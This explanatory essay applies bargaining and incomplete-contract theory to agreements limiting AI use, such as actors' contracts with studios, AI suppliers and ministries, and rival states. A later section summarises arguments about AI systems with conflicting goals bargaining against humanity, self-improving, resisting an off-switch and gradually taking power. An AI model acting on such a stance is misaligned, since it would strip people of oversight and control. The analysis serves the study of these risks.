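# Negotiating limits on AI use when one side's bargaining power falls as AI improves

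## How better AI can weaken one side of an agreement

An agreement to limit AI use is a contract, law or treaty in which at least one side accepts restrictions on what it may do with AI systems, usually for a fixed number of years. The restrictions can be deployment limits, which cover where, how or for what someone may use a system, or capability limits, which cover how powerful a system anyone may build. Under either kind, AI keeps improving during the agreement, and by the end one side may need the other much less than at the start.

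In June 2026, members of SAG-AFTRA, the US screen actors' union, ratified a four-year contract with the major studios. The studios agreed that they do not intend to put an AI-generated performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The union can bargain over such uses and take violations to arbitration, but it cannot call a strike over AI until 2030, as RedShark News reported in *No more strikes?* (2026). By then, the studios may need actors much less than they do now.

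If that happens, the union is the declining party, the side whose bargaining power falls as AI improves, and the studios are the rising party. The labels describe how each side's bargaining power is changing, so a state well ahead of its rival in AI is still the declining party if the rival is catching up.

### Bargaining power and the disagreement point

Bargaining power, or leverage, is how much a side can obtain because the other side would lose more by refusing a deal. Economists work it out from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without a deal. In an example from Muthoo's *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (2000), a seller would accept as little as £50,000 for her house and a buyer would pay up to £70,000. A sale creates a gain of £20,000 for them to share. If they are equally impatient, they will probably split it evenly and settle on £60,000. If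 the buyer is desperate for somewhere to live and the seller is in no hurry, the price rises towards £69,000.

The same arithmetic works for a union and a studio. In an invented example, a season of shows earns $100 million for the two sides to divide if the actors work. Without a deal, the studio earns $20 million from its old films and the actors earn $20 million from other jobs. The deal therefore adds $60 million to their combined income. Each side gets half of that gain on top of the $20 million it would have earned anyway, for a total of $50 million each.

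Now suppose AI improves until the studio could earn $60 million without the actors. The deal then adds only $20 million, each side takes $10 million of it, and the actors end up with $30 million. They act as well as before and the season still earns $100 million, but they get $20 million less because the studio's alternative has improved.

| Invented case ($ million) | Studio's fallback | Actors' fallback | Gain from a deal | Studio gets | Actors get |
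|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI improves | 20 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Studio can partly do without actors | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 30 |
| Actors' other work shrinks as well | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 25 |

In the last row, the actors' other work dries up. The two sides together then gain more from a deal, but the actors get less out of it. Under an equal split, the declining party gets (V + D − R) / 2, where V is the value of the deal, D is the declining party's fallback and R is the rising party's. Each extra dollar in R reduces the declining party's payoff by fifty cents. If R rose to 80 in the second row, there would be nothing left to share and the actors would get only their fallback of 20.

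The equal split follows from a more general rule. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that the parties settle on the deal that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. Later versions give the two gains different weights, to allow for differences in patience, speed or the ability to commit to a position. If the studio's weight were three quarters, it would take $15 million of that last $20 million and leave the actors with $25 million. People do not bargain this precisely, so the direction of the effect matters more for AI agreements than the exact amounts.

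In a labour dispute, the fallback is largely whatever each side can live on during a strike, so unions build up strike funds and firms build up stocks in advance. Muthoo gives the example of Margaret Thatcher, who got the Coal Board to stockpile a year's worth of coal before she took on the miners. A studio with AI that can produce watchable episodes has a similar reserve, but one that does not run down. The 2026 actors' contract bars studios from using an actor's digital replica during a strike if that use requires the actor's consent. This matters because it keeps the studios' fallback weaker than the technology would allow.

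A side's disagreement point can be worse than its situation before the other side came along. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calls that earlier situation the no-interaction baseline and points out that bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point. If AI also takes the actors' other work, they may sign willingly, be better off than if they had refused, and still be poorer than they were before AI existed. So an agreement that both sides accepted is poor evidence that neither lost from the change in technology.

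### How a side loses its leverage

Better AI can weaken the bargaining position of workers facing an employer, an AI company facing a state customer, a lagging state facing a leading one, a government facing AI companies, and perhaps people facing AI systems themselves. The causes differ enough to treat separately, because a clause that protects against one may do nothing about another.

**The work or product becomes replaceable.** This happens to the actors if synthetic performers become good enough, and to any workforce whose tasks an employer can hand to software. It also happens to a lagging state if its main contribution to a joint project was skilled labour that the leading state's AI can now supply. Mohseni gives an upper limit on what the weaker side can get. If the stronger side does not care about the weaker one and has nothing to fear from it, it will give up at most the fraction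 of its output that it would lose by going on alone. If it could achieve 70% of its output alone, it will concede at most 30%.

Mohseni writes about bargaining between people and AI systems. Suppose people need a fifth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, and need no more than that to keep doing the work AI depends on. Exchange can then keep them at that level only while AI could achieve less than 80% of its output without them. Past that point, the terms depend on whether the AI cares about people, or on what people can do to it if bargaining fails. This bargaining need not involve formal negotiation, since Mohseni requires only that each side can affect how the other fares. The argument assumes that AI will become more independent of people as it improves, but the model does not prove this.

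**The other side finds more suppliers.** An AI company that sells to a defence ministry can lose leverage even as the ministry's need for AI grows, if other companies begin to offer something as good. Mohseni proves an extreme version: if a buyer can get the same input from any of several identical suppliers, each supplier gets only its disagreement payoff, however badly the buyer needs the input. AI companies are not identical, but their best models have become closer in capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and no other company's model caught up until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. In June 2026 the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were less than a point apart, well inside the margin of error. A month later Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came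 within about five points of them. In 2023, a supplier that wanted to forbid certain military uses of its model could have told a customer that there was nothing comparable to buy, but that is much harder to say now.

**A chokepoint stops mattering.** A chokepoint is something the other side needs and cannot get elsewhere, such as advanced chips or rare expertise. Controlling one gives a group far more leverage than its size alone would. In an example that Mohseni computes, a small group that controls what AI depends on stays better off than it was before AI until AI is nearly independent of people, while the rest of the population loses that security much earlier. Similarly, a few stars in a union whom audiences will not accept in synthetic form could keep their terms long after extras have lost theirs.

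Controlling something the other side needs gives a state bargaining power only until the other side can get it elsewhere. A state that controls the supply of advanced chips can extract promises from a rival that has to import them by threatening to stop sales, but that threat matters little once the rival makes its own. If only a government's specialists could judge whether an AI model helps people build weapons, AI companies would need that government's help until AI systems could do the specialists' work.

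A threat can also weaken because its target grows richer, even if the target can't avoid the penalty. A $40 million penalty is serious for a company that earns $100 million but minor for one that earns $5 billion. Mohseni identifies two sources of human leverage over AI, being needed and being able to impose losses, and measures the second against what the AI can produce. If the losses people can impose stay fixed while the AI's output grows, this second kind of leverage approaches zero. Regulators that fine AI companies fixed sums have the same problem on a smaller scale.

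### When better AI adds to a side's leverage

Decline isn't inevitable for workers or anyone else on the list. In the invented season of shows, AI could make each actor's performance more valuable, say by making effects cheap, so that the season earns $140 million. If both fallbacks stay at $20 million, the deal adds $100 million and the actors get $70 million, which is $20 million more than before. If the studio's fallback also rises to $60 million, the actors get $50 million, the same as before.

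So if the actors' own fallback is unchanged, AI weakens their position when it adds more to what the studio can do alone than to what the two can do together. Economists call the case that favours the actors complementarity. In that case, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in a passage Mohseni quotes, "people remain indispensable for value creation and retain bargaining power". New tasks for people may keep appearing, in which case AI could go on depending on people indefinitely. Growth also helps, because as AI makes resources more productive in human hands, people need a smaller share to be as well off as before, and a smaller share is easier to bargain for.

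Customers can also lose bargaining power to suppliers. A ministry that has built its planning systems, staff training and security approvals around one company's model cannot switch to another in a month, even if a rival's benchmark scores are close. Its alternatives to a deal are now worse, which strengthens the supplier's position. Over a single contract, rivals can catch up in capability, which helps the ministry, while switching becomes harder, which helps the supplier. Capability scores alone don't show which effect is larger.

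People can lose leverage without losing anything else. Mohseni concedes that failed bargaining would leave them no worse off if an AI could get everything it wanted without affecting what they have. But when both sides want the same land, energy or materials, a much richer AI can outbid people for them even if it isn't hostile.

### How much AI changes within one term

Negotiators can no longer safely assume that AI will be much the same at the end of a three-year contract as it was at the start. Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models that did not reason step by step before answering. At the recent pace, the best score would rise by 42 points during a three-year agreement, more than the 36 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Anthropic's Claude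 Fable 5 in June 2026. It would rise by 56 points over four years and 70 over five. These projections extend a straight line well past the data, and the pace could speed up or slow down.

Single abilities can improve much faster than the index. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI agents can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions. When it launched in March 2026, every frontier system scored below 1%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 7.8% on the official setup, The Decoder reported. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by early September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup, and 99.9% with an adapter that lets the model keep its earlier reasoning from one step to the next. The rise from below 1% to 62.7% took about half a year,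 or an eighth of the length of the actors' contract. The gap between the two September scores came from the software around the model, so negotiators who watch only for new models can miss a change of that size.

These figures measure capability, which is not the same as bargaining power. A model that wins at unfamiliar games cannot necessarily play the lead in a film. In Mohseni's model, even an AI that becomes ten times as productive gains no bargaining power if it still needs people to the same degree, because its output with people and its output without them have grown in proportion. (This holds when people have no power to impose costs on the AI; where they have some, the growth makes that power count for less.) Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how far AI depends on people as well as how capable it is. For a union, that would mean tracking how many roles studios can fill without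 its members, which is harder to find out than a benchmark score but much more useful.

### Term, lapse, renewal and reversion

The term of an agreement is the period for which it binds the parties. When the term ends, they may renew the agreement on the old conditions or on new ones. If it ends with no successor, it has lapsed. Reversion means whatever then applies, which may be the general law, an older agreement, or no rules at all.

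In the invented example, actors who signed when the split was even would receive $50 million a season until the agreement expired, even if the studio's fallback rose to $60 million in the meantime. At renewal, the two sides would bargain from their new fallbacks, and the actors would get $30 million. A longer term delays this drop but may also make it larger. The prospect of such a drop can even prevent an initial deal, because the side gaining power may be unable to promise credibly that it won't use that power later. This is known as the commitment problem.

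A contract's terms can continue past its expiry date. The actors' previous contract, SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), had a term ending on 30 June 2026, but it was to continue after that until either side ended it with at least sixty days' written notice. Such details determine who is under pressure when renewal talks begin, because they set the disagreement point, which is what each side gets without a new deal. If the old terms stayed in force until both sides agreed on new ones, the actors in the example would keep their $50 million by refusing to sign, and would have no reason to accept $30 million. If the studio can end the old terms on sixty days' notice, the actors are protected only until the notice period ends.

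## Theory: why a side that is losing power may refuse a good deal

A side that expects to lose leverage can still hurt the other side by refusing a deal now. Refusing also hurts the side that refuses, so some agreement would leave both better off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) explains how two rational, well-informed states can fail to reach such an agreement. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that the same mechanism underlies several kinds of conflict. Both papers are about war, but "fighting" can stand for other refusals that hurt both sides, such as a long strike, a ban on a product or a supplier's decision to cut off a customer.

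### The shifting-power model, step by step

Two sides share a benefit worth 1 in every period, forever. At the start of each period, the rising party proposes a split, and the declining party accepts or refuses. A refusal leads to one decisive contest, and the winner takes the whole benefit from then on. The declining party wins with probability p1 if it refuses in the first period, and with a lower probability, p2, if it refuses later. Refusing also lowers its payoff by a one-off amount, c. Both sides know all this in advance.

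Both sides also value later benefits less than immediate ones. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is what a benefit of 1 next period is worth today. With δ = 0.9, a benefit of 1 every period forever, starting now, is worth 1/(1−δ) = 10 today.

To solve the model, start with the later periods. Once power has shifted, the declining party can expect p2/(1−δ) − c from refusing, and the rising party has no reason to offer more than that. In the first period, refusing is worth p1/(1−δ) − c. The most the rising party can hand over to prevent a refusal is the whole of that period's flow, which is 1. It can promise generous shares for later, but the declining party knows it will then get only what its reduced chance of winning can extract. So a deal is possible only if

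p1/(1−δ) − c ≤ 1 + δ(p2/(1−δ) − c)

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) and collecting the terms in c gives

p1 ≤ (1−δ) + δ·p2 + (1−δ)²·c

Fearon writes the same condition in terms of the rising side's chances. It holds as long as a later refusal would still be worth something to the declining side. The table uses δ = 0.9, c = 1 and p1 = 0.7, so refusing now is worth 7 − 1 = 6.

| Chance of winning later (p2) | Right-hand side of the condition | Refusing now is worth | Accepting is worth at most | Result |
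|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.704 | 6 | 6.04 | Deal |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 6 | 5.5 | Refusal |
| 0.30 | 0.38 | 6 | 2.8 | Refusal |

Refusal leaves both parties with less than a lasting deal would. If the contest also reduces the rising party's payoff by 1, then with p1 = 0.7 the declining party can expect 6 and the rising party 2, out of a flow worth 10. A permanent split of 65% to 35% would give them 6.5 and 3.5, and the rising party would gladly promise it. But once the declining party's chance of winning has fallen to 0.3, the rising party could cut the declining party's share to 20%, and the declining party would do no better by refusing. Both parties can foresee this at the start, so the declining party has no reason to rely on the promise.

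The declining state in this model fights because it "fears the peace it will have to accept". Fearon stresses that it need not expect an attack, and neither side lies or misjudges the other. The declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could bind itself to fight rather than accept any later cut, its bargaining power would not fall and it would have no reason to fight now. Similarly, a union might like to bind its future members to strike over any loss of AI protections, but those members might well prefer to settle when the time came.

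In Fearon's model, no third party can enforce promises between states. Screen actors can go to arbitration, so the studios' promises can hold for the length of the contract even if the actors' leverage collapses before it ends. The actors' commitment problem begins with the next contract, whereas two states that sign an AI treaty face the problem as soon as they sign.

### The speed of the shift

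With these numbers, the declining party will accept a fall of at most about 4.4 percentage points in one period. But it will accept the full fall from 0.7 to 0.3 if that takes ten periods, at four points a period. To get it to wait, the rising party has to give it 96% of the flow in the first period, then four points less each period until it gets 60% in the tenth, and 20% from then on. The two sides can therefore reach a deal despite a large decline if the decline is slow enough for the rising party to compensate the other side along the way.

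Powell states the point more generally, using a condition first published in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004). A deal fails if what the rising side could secure by fighting grows in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what remains of the total after each side gets what it could secure by fighting.

The exact threshold depends on the rules. In one version, Powell lets the declining party make the offers and assumes that fighting destroys a fixed fraction of the flow for good. If that fraction is 20% and both sides are very patient, a deal is still possible with a fall of up to 25 points. The figure of 4.4 points is therefore not a guide to real negotiations, but in both versions a large enough fall in one period prevents a deal. The comparison also suggests that patient parties have a stronger reason to settle when fighting would do lasting damage, as when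 a strike drives audiences away for good, than when it would cause a one-off loss, such as a few months' income.

Powell finds the same mechanism in studies of coups, long civil wars and legislation. A party that expects to lose office may lock its policies into rigid, less efficient institutions so that its successors cannot undo them. A legislature that expects AI companies to gain political influence has a similar reason to pass a blunt ban while it can, even if a flexible rule would work better.

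Fearon's main historical case supports a weaker claim than the algebra does. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon calls such a deal "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". He doubts that fear of decline produced the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. The fear made them more willing to risk war. It is reasonable to expect that in AI negotiations, too, a looming loss of leverage is more likely to add to other causes of failure than to cause failure alone.

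### Concessions that give the other side power

Power can shift because of the deal itself, as well as for outside reasons, when the two sides are dividing a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders believed that Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A union faces a similar choice if studios ask to train AI systems on its members' performances. The members may welcome the fee, but better synthetic performers would weaken them in the next round of talks.

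*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models this problem with two states that divide territory. In each period, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or fights. The chance of winning depends on how much territory each state held in the previous period, so every concession weakens the state that makes it. Fearon proves that this state still never fights over the first slice of territory, provided that a small transfer causes only a small change in the odds, because the demanding state can always find a slice too small to be worth a war.

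Fearon calls this "salami tactics", a term from Thomas Schelling. If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, it loses a slice of c(1−δ)² each period, where c is its cost of fighting and δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.9 and c = 1, the slice is 1% of all the territory, so a state that starts with half disappears after fifty periods, and at no point would it have done better by fighting. If fighting costs it twice as much, the slices are twice as large, so it lasts half as long.

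Concessions do not always continue until one side has everything. Suppose each extra percentage point of territory adds only half a point to a state's chance of winning. Starting from an equal split, the state making the demands then stops gaining when it holds 70%. How far concessions go depends on how strongly each one affects the next negotiation. Data that studios could easily buy elsewhere would add little to their leverage, while the recorded performances of a whole profession might add a great deal. A union that looks only at this year's fee will overlook how the data it gives up affects later negotiations.

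If a small concession causes a sudden jump in power, the weaker side may fight over it. Powell shows that when fighting remains harmful even to very patient states, the jump has to be large, at least 25 points if fighting destroys 20% of the benefits. Powell doubts that natural barriers such as rivers often produce jumps of that size, but some AI concessions might. If a company gives a customer a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the customer can run the model without the company, whereas half of the weights would be of little use.

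### Negotiating over power itself

Fearon (1995) noted that a rising state can have a reason to limit its new strength, because doing so may prevent an attack. Chadefaux (2011) proved this in *Bargaining over power* and asked why states would ever fail to limit their strength in this way.

In Chadefaux's model, two states bargain across two periods, and every offer covers both territory and military resources. The resources have no value in themselves, but each state's share of them determines its chance of winning a war in the next period. Chadefaux proves that war never occurs under these conditions, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been, because the rising state can give up enough resources now to make its later restraint believable.

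The earlier example shows why the rising party would want to limit its own power. If it lets the declining party's chance fall from 0.7 to 0.3, the declining party refuses a deal and the rising party can expect a payoff of 2. If it gives up enough of its new strength to keep that chance at 0.66, the declining party accepts a deal worth 6 and the rising party keeps 4.

Chadefaux finds many such bargains in history. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, whose navy was growing fast, destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951, France and Germany placed their coal and steel industries under a common authority. It could monitor both countries and give early warning of rearmament, though it could not physically force either to comply. The arrangement also left Germany's economy free to grow. For AI, the closest equivalent would be joint monitoring of data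 centres and chips.

None of these cases shows that war would have followed without the bargain. Chadefaux argues that the cases understate how common such restraint is, because states often hold back quietly to avoid alarming a rival. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, since even a peaceful period with no treaty can then count as evidence for it.

The proof depends on conditions that often fail, which Chadefaux discusses at length. For example, a state cannot hand over morale, training, knowledge or experience. Chadefaux argues that limiting material assets is enough, because the others need them to be effective. Similarly, AI researchers cannot unlearn a training method, but a state can limit the chips they use to apply it. This argument is weaker if better methods let researchers do the same work with far fewer chips.

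Power may also change in large steps, as when a state gets its first nuclear weapon. A side that can give up power only in large steps may concede too little to reassure its rival, or so much that it becomes the side with reason to fear the future. AI capability can also change in large steps. A change in the software around GPT-6 Astra was enough to sharply raise its score on unfamiliar games, and a limit that applied only to the model would not have covered that change.

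A harder obstacle arises when the same asset brings both benefits and power, as money does. In Chadefaux's example, China might refuse to slow its economic growth to reassure its neighbours. Fearon had found that bargaining over such assets stays peaceful if power changes smoothly, but that result assumes that both sides are equally patient. Chadefaux shows that bargaining can break down if the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side does, because the rising side would have to give up a lot now for later gains that it values little. AI fits this description because the model that gives a company its leverage also earns its revenue. A company that needs to show its investors growth this year may refuse a limit that would benefit it over ten years. Chadefaux warns that nobody can observe patience directly, so it is difficult to predict who will refuse.

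A side gives up more by restraining itself when it has rivals outside the deal. A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour also becomes weaker relative to its other neighbours, and this loss grows with the number of neighbours. Likewise, an AI company that slows down to satisfy a government becomes weaker relative to its competitors. Chadefaux's three-state model leaves out alliances, so we cannot use it to judge how far a joint limit on all the competitors would help.

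Domestic politics can also hinder a deal. Many on the Japanese right considered it treason when Prime Minister Hamaguchi signed the 1930 naval agreement, and someone tried to assassinate him that year. Even a leader who makes such a deal safely cannot bind a successor who wants weapons for their own sake.

### Deployment limits and capability limits

Chadefaux separates benefits, which people value directly, from capabilities, which decide who would win a contest. Most deployment limits divide benefits. Suppose studios agree not to use synthetic extras for four years but keep improving them. Human extras keep their work for those four years, then face studios as strong as they would have been without the agreement. In the model, the agreement raises the declining party's share now but leaves p2 unchanged. A capability limit can raise p2, because it restricts what the rising party could do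 if bargaining failed.

This gives a declining party a reason to prefer capability limits, but these limits can also lack credibility. A scrapped battleship takes years to rebuild, whereas an agreement not to train a larger model is a promise about future behavior, which the rising party already had trouble making credible. Such a promise reassures the other side only if that side can detect a breach and respond before the new model changes the balance. The same condition applies to capability limits that AI companies have proposed for themselves.

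Chadefaux's game ends after two periods, so the proof does not cover what happens when a limit expires. If the rising party can then catch up with the frontier immediately, the agreement has only postponed the sudden fall in the other side's power. The lesson about speed suggests lifting a limit in small steps over several years, so that power never shifts much at once.

Enforcing the limit may be expensive for as long as it lasts. Powell describes a separate route to war in which a state can deter its rival but tires of paying for it. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to John Foster Dulles that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A state that has to watch a rival's data centres for decades could conclude that destroying them would be cheaper.

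Some limits on how AI is used also limit bargaining power. The actors' contract bans the use of certain digital replicas during strikes. This is a deployment limit, but it weakens the studios' fallback much as a capability limit would. Deployment limits may also slow a company's progress if it needs the revenue or data from the forbidden uses. By contrast, a cap on the best model's capability does little for a supplier whose main problem is that five rivals now sell something equally good. A limit of either kind protects a declining party's future leverage only if it changes what the rising party could do without an agreement.

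Some parties that are losing power cannot negotiate a capability limit because the other side does not control how AI develops. Studios that buy AI from outside companies, for example, cannot promise actors that those companies will stop improving it. The actors' union can limit how studios use AI, but for anything more it would have to persuade AI companies or legislators, with whom it has no contract.

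### The model applied to conflict over AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's and Powell's work to AI systems with broadly human-level power, goals that conflict with ours and the ability to plan strategically. He expects humanity to be the side that loses power, because AI systems improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI may come to improve itself. He worries most about sudden gains, since they leave little time to bargain, and proposes capping increases in AI capability.

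Goldstein adds that the most important disputes might be over power itself. If people and AI systems bargained over whether the systems may improve themselves, a compromise that allowed limited improvement would also allow a limited shift in power. A bargain over an off-switch would shift power too, because an AI that accepts one becomes weaker. Goldstein concludes that there is no obvious compromise on self-improvement. Fearon's 1996 model suggests a less stark answer, because it allows a long series of peaceful deals as long as each one shifts power only slightly. The danger for people would then be a gradual loss of power, like that of the state losing 1% of the territory at a time.

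The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of war between states before any one of them develops superintelligence. In the model, with δ = 0.9 and c = 1, a state that expects to have no chance of prevailing later will refuse every deal today if its present chance is above 20%.

The essay *Freeing Thucydides*, which its author labels speculative, is more hopeful. A Thucydides trap is a war that begins because an established power fears a rising one, as Sparta feared Athens. The essay develops a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris that AI could end such traps. It grants that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but argues that higher stakes also increase the pressure to negotiate. One reader replied that higher stakes could just as well make the risk of losing intolerable.

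In the model, whether higher stakes make a deal easier depends on which stakes rise. A deal becomes easier if fighting grows more destructive while the prize stays the same, and harder if only the prize grows. If both double, nothing changes. Even when higher stakes produce a deal, it can be a bad one for the declining party. When that party's chance of winning a fight is about to fall from 0.7 to 0.3, its loss from refusing has to rise from 1 to 6, which is 60% of the value of the whole flow, before it will accept. It then gets one period's benefits and nothing afterwards, and accepts only because fighting would leave it worse off.

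### Where the assumptions may fail

In the model, a declining party has a strong reason to refuse early because a victory lasts for ever. If winning brought only one period's benefits, the rising party could always match them with a generous offer today, and the declining party would lose that reason to refuse. Few strikes bring permanent gains. A union that strikes to win a four-year contract will have to negotiate again in four years, when it is weaker. The model fits a union better if a strike can win something durable, such as a permanent right or a law. Between states, it fits an attack that destroys a rival's AI programme for good much better than one that delays it by a year.

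Fearon also assumes that the rising party can hand over no more than the current period's flow, but a studio with access to credit can offer more. In the example where p2 falls to 0.3, the declining party needs 3.2 more than it can get by accepting. The rising party could borrow that amount against its future gains, pay it immediately and still do better than it would by fighting. The declining party would then not have to rely on a later promise for that money. This solution suits companies better than states, and it fails if the declining party wants safety or control, which no one can hand over in advance.

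Parties are rarely single actors. Powell shows that two states that would otherwise settle can go to war when one of them contains rival factions. The divided state's leaders may gain from a war that harms their country if victory makes them more likely to stay in office. Similarly, union leaders may prefer a strike to the best available AI terms if their members would vote them out for accepting those terms. Members can also disagree with each other because stars lose leverage more slowly than extras.

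The assumption of complete information is plainly false for AI. Goldstein points out that nobody can convert a benchmark score into a chance of winning a conflict. Each side may also have reasons to hide what it knows. In 1904 Japan could not convince Russia of its military strength without revealing how it planned to fight, and Russia refused to compromise with a country it expected to beat. A studio that knew it could soon do without actors would have reason to hide this from them just before a strike vote. But better measurement would not remove the commitment problem. Powell observes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims. Similarly, actors might be more inclined to strike if they learned exactly how fast they were becoming replaceable.

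The declining party also has to foresee the shift. If it underestimates the shift, it will sign a deal it would otherwise have refused and discover the loss at renewal. Tingley (2011) drew on Fearon's model for a laboratory study, which is one way to find out whether people look that far ahead. Even careful forecasters could reach opposite decisions. Suppose the declining party's chance of winning will either stay at 0.7 or collapse to 0.3. If it puts the risk of collapse at 10%, its expected later chance is 0.66 and a deal is possible. At 20%, its expected chance is 0.62 and it refuses.

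## Theory: what happens when a contract cannot foresee the technology

Actors who correctly expect to lose leverage may still be unable to write a contract that protects them, because nobody in 2026 can list the uses of AI that studios will have thought of by 2030. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves open what happens in some possible situations. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) lists the usual explanations: the parties cannot foresee every situation, writing them all down costs too much, and so does getting a court to enforce the result. A longer contract doesn't necessarily help. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) reports that General Motors and the United Auto Workers covered important gaps in their 1,700-page contract by informal agreement.

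The actors' phrase "significant additional value" has all these problems. It is unclear whether a lower wage bill counts as value to a film. A precise definition would need exceptions for crowds, stunts, dead actors and kinds of film that don't exist yet. Enforcement is also hard, because both sides may observe something they cannot prove. Everyone on a set may know that the studio chose a synthetic performer to save money, yet have no evidence that would convince an arbitrator. "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence, is worse as a contract term. Experts disagree about what it means, and the company with the best evidence may stand to gain or lose money depending on the answer.

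### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, the book sells well, and the contract doesn't cover a second run. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) use this example to distinguish specific rights, which the contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. The asset's owner holds the residual rights, so whoever owns the press decides whether to print more.

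The publisher will probably get its extra copies anyway. If they are worth £30,000 to the publisher and cost £10,000 to print, a new deal gives the two sides a £20,000 gain to share. Grossman and Hart assume that they split it equally, so a printer who owns the press makes £10,000. A publisher that owned the press could hire someone else to run it and keep the whole £20,000. Ownership changes how the gain is divided because it changes what each side can do if talks fail.

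*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership of an asset as simply the right to exclude other people from it. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers has that right, and can cut off access if a customer uses the model in a way nobody foresaw. If the customer holds the model's weights, the customer can go ahead with that use, and the company would have to sue to stop it.

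The wording of a contract can also assign the residual right. If the contract lets a studio use an actor's digital replica only in listed ways, the actor decides about every new use, but if it allows any use it does not forbid, the studio decides. Over four years of fast progress in AI, this choice of wording could easily matter more than any of the listed uses.

Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, point out that the parties can always scrap their contract and write another, which severely limits the revisions they can arrange in advance. A union and a studio might agree to stop filming for a year if they cannot settle a dispute over AI. But once the dispute arose, both would gain by dropping that clause, so neither would take the threat seriously. A clause that benefits one side is more likely to last because that side will refuse to give it up.

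### How fear of hold-up reduces investment

Hold-up means extracting better terms from the other side once it has invested in a relationship and depends on it. Hart and Moore illustrate hold-up with a chef on a luxury yacht. A cuisine costs the chef 100 to learn and is worth 240 to one tycoon and nothing to anyone else. The chef and the tycoon cannot write a long-term contract, so they bargain over the price after the chef has trained.

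If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs agreement from both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split of 240 gives the chef 80, so he doesn't train, even though training would create a net gain of 140. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef can leave out the skipper, who is easy to replace. The chef then gets half of 240, which is 120, so he trains.

Suppose that by the time they bargain, the tycoon also has an AI machine that can cook meals worth 60 if it can use the yacht's galley.

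| Owner of the yacht | Tycoon's machine | Chef gets if trained | Chef gets if untrained | Change from training, after its cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipper | None | 80 | 0 | −20 |
| Tycoon | None | 120 | 0 | +20 |
| Tycoon | Worth 60 | 90 | 0 | −10 |
| Chef | Worth 60 | 120 | 30 | −10 |

With the machine aboard, training still adds 180 and costs 100, but the chef would get only half of that 180, so he doesn't train. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef has no reason to train once the machine's meals are worth more than 40, although training is worthwhile until they are worth 140. So a mediocre machine can deter someone from learning to do the job much better. If the chef owns the yacht, he can charge the tycoon 30 to use the galley, which protects his income but doesn't restore his reason to train. If the tycoon owns it, a binding promise to pay the chef 110 for the finished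 service would restore that reason and leave the tycoon with 130 instead of 60.

In Grossman and Hart's model, people deciding how much to invest give half the weight to what they would get if bargaining broke down, even though it never does, and this distorts their investment. It can also lead to wasted effort. Baker and colleagues show that a supplier may work to make its product more valuable to other buyers just to get a better price from its main one. Similarly, an AI company that expects a ministry to force worse terms on it later may assign its engineers to winning other customers.

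### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described hold-up between governments and foreign companies in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A government that wants a mine offers low taxes and other generous terms, because the company could invest elsewhere. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't move it, so the government can raise taxes or demand a share of ownership. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

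The mining company loses leverage because its own fallback gets worse, while actors facing better AI lose it mainly because the studio's fallback improves. If the two sides split the gains from a deal equally, a dollar's change in either fallback does the same harm, but the defences differ. A mining company can invest in stages or demand guarantees before it spends anything. Actors can refuse to be scanned, but they can't stop AI companies from improving synthetic performers by other means. The mining company also regains some leverage whenever the government wants another mine, whereas a workforce that software has replaced may have nothing more to offer.

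Vernon thought that foreign investors whose technology kept changing were less likely than mining companies to lose bargaining power, because the host government continued to need what they brought. An AI supplier has this protection while it stays ahead of its rivals. If it has paid to build a secure system for one ministry and its rivals then catch up, it loses leverage both because it cannot easily recover that money elsewhere and because the ministry has other suppliers to choose from.

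### Contract terms that might protect the declining party

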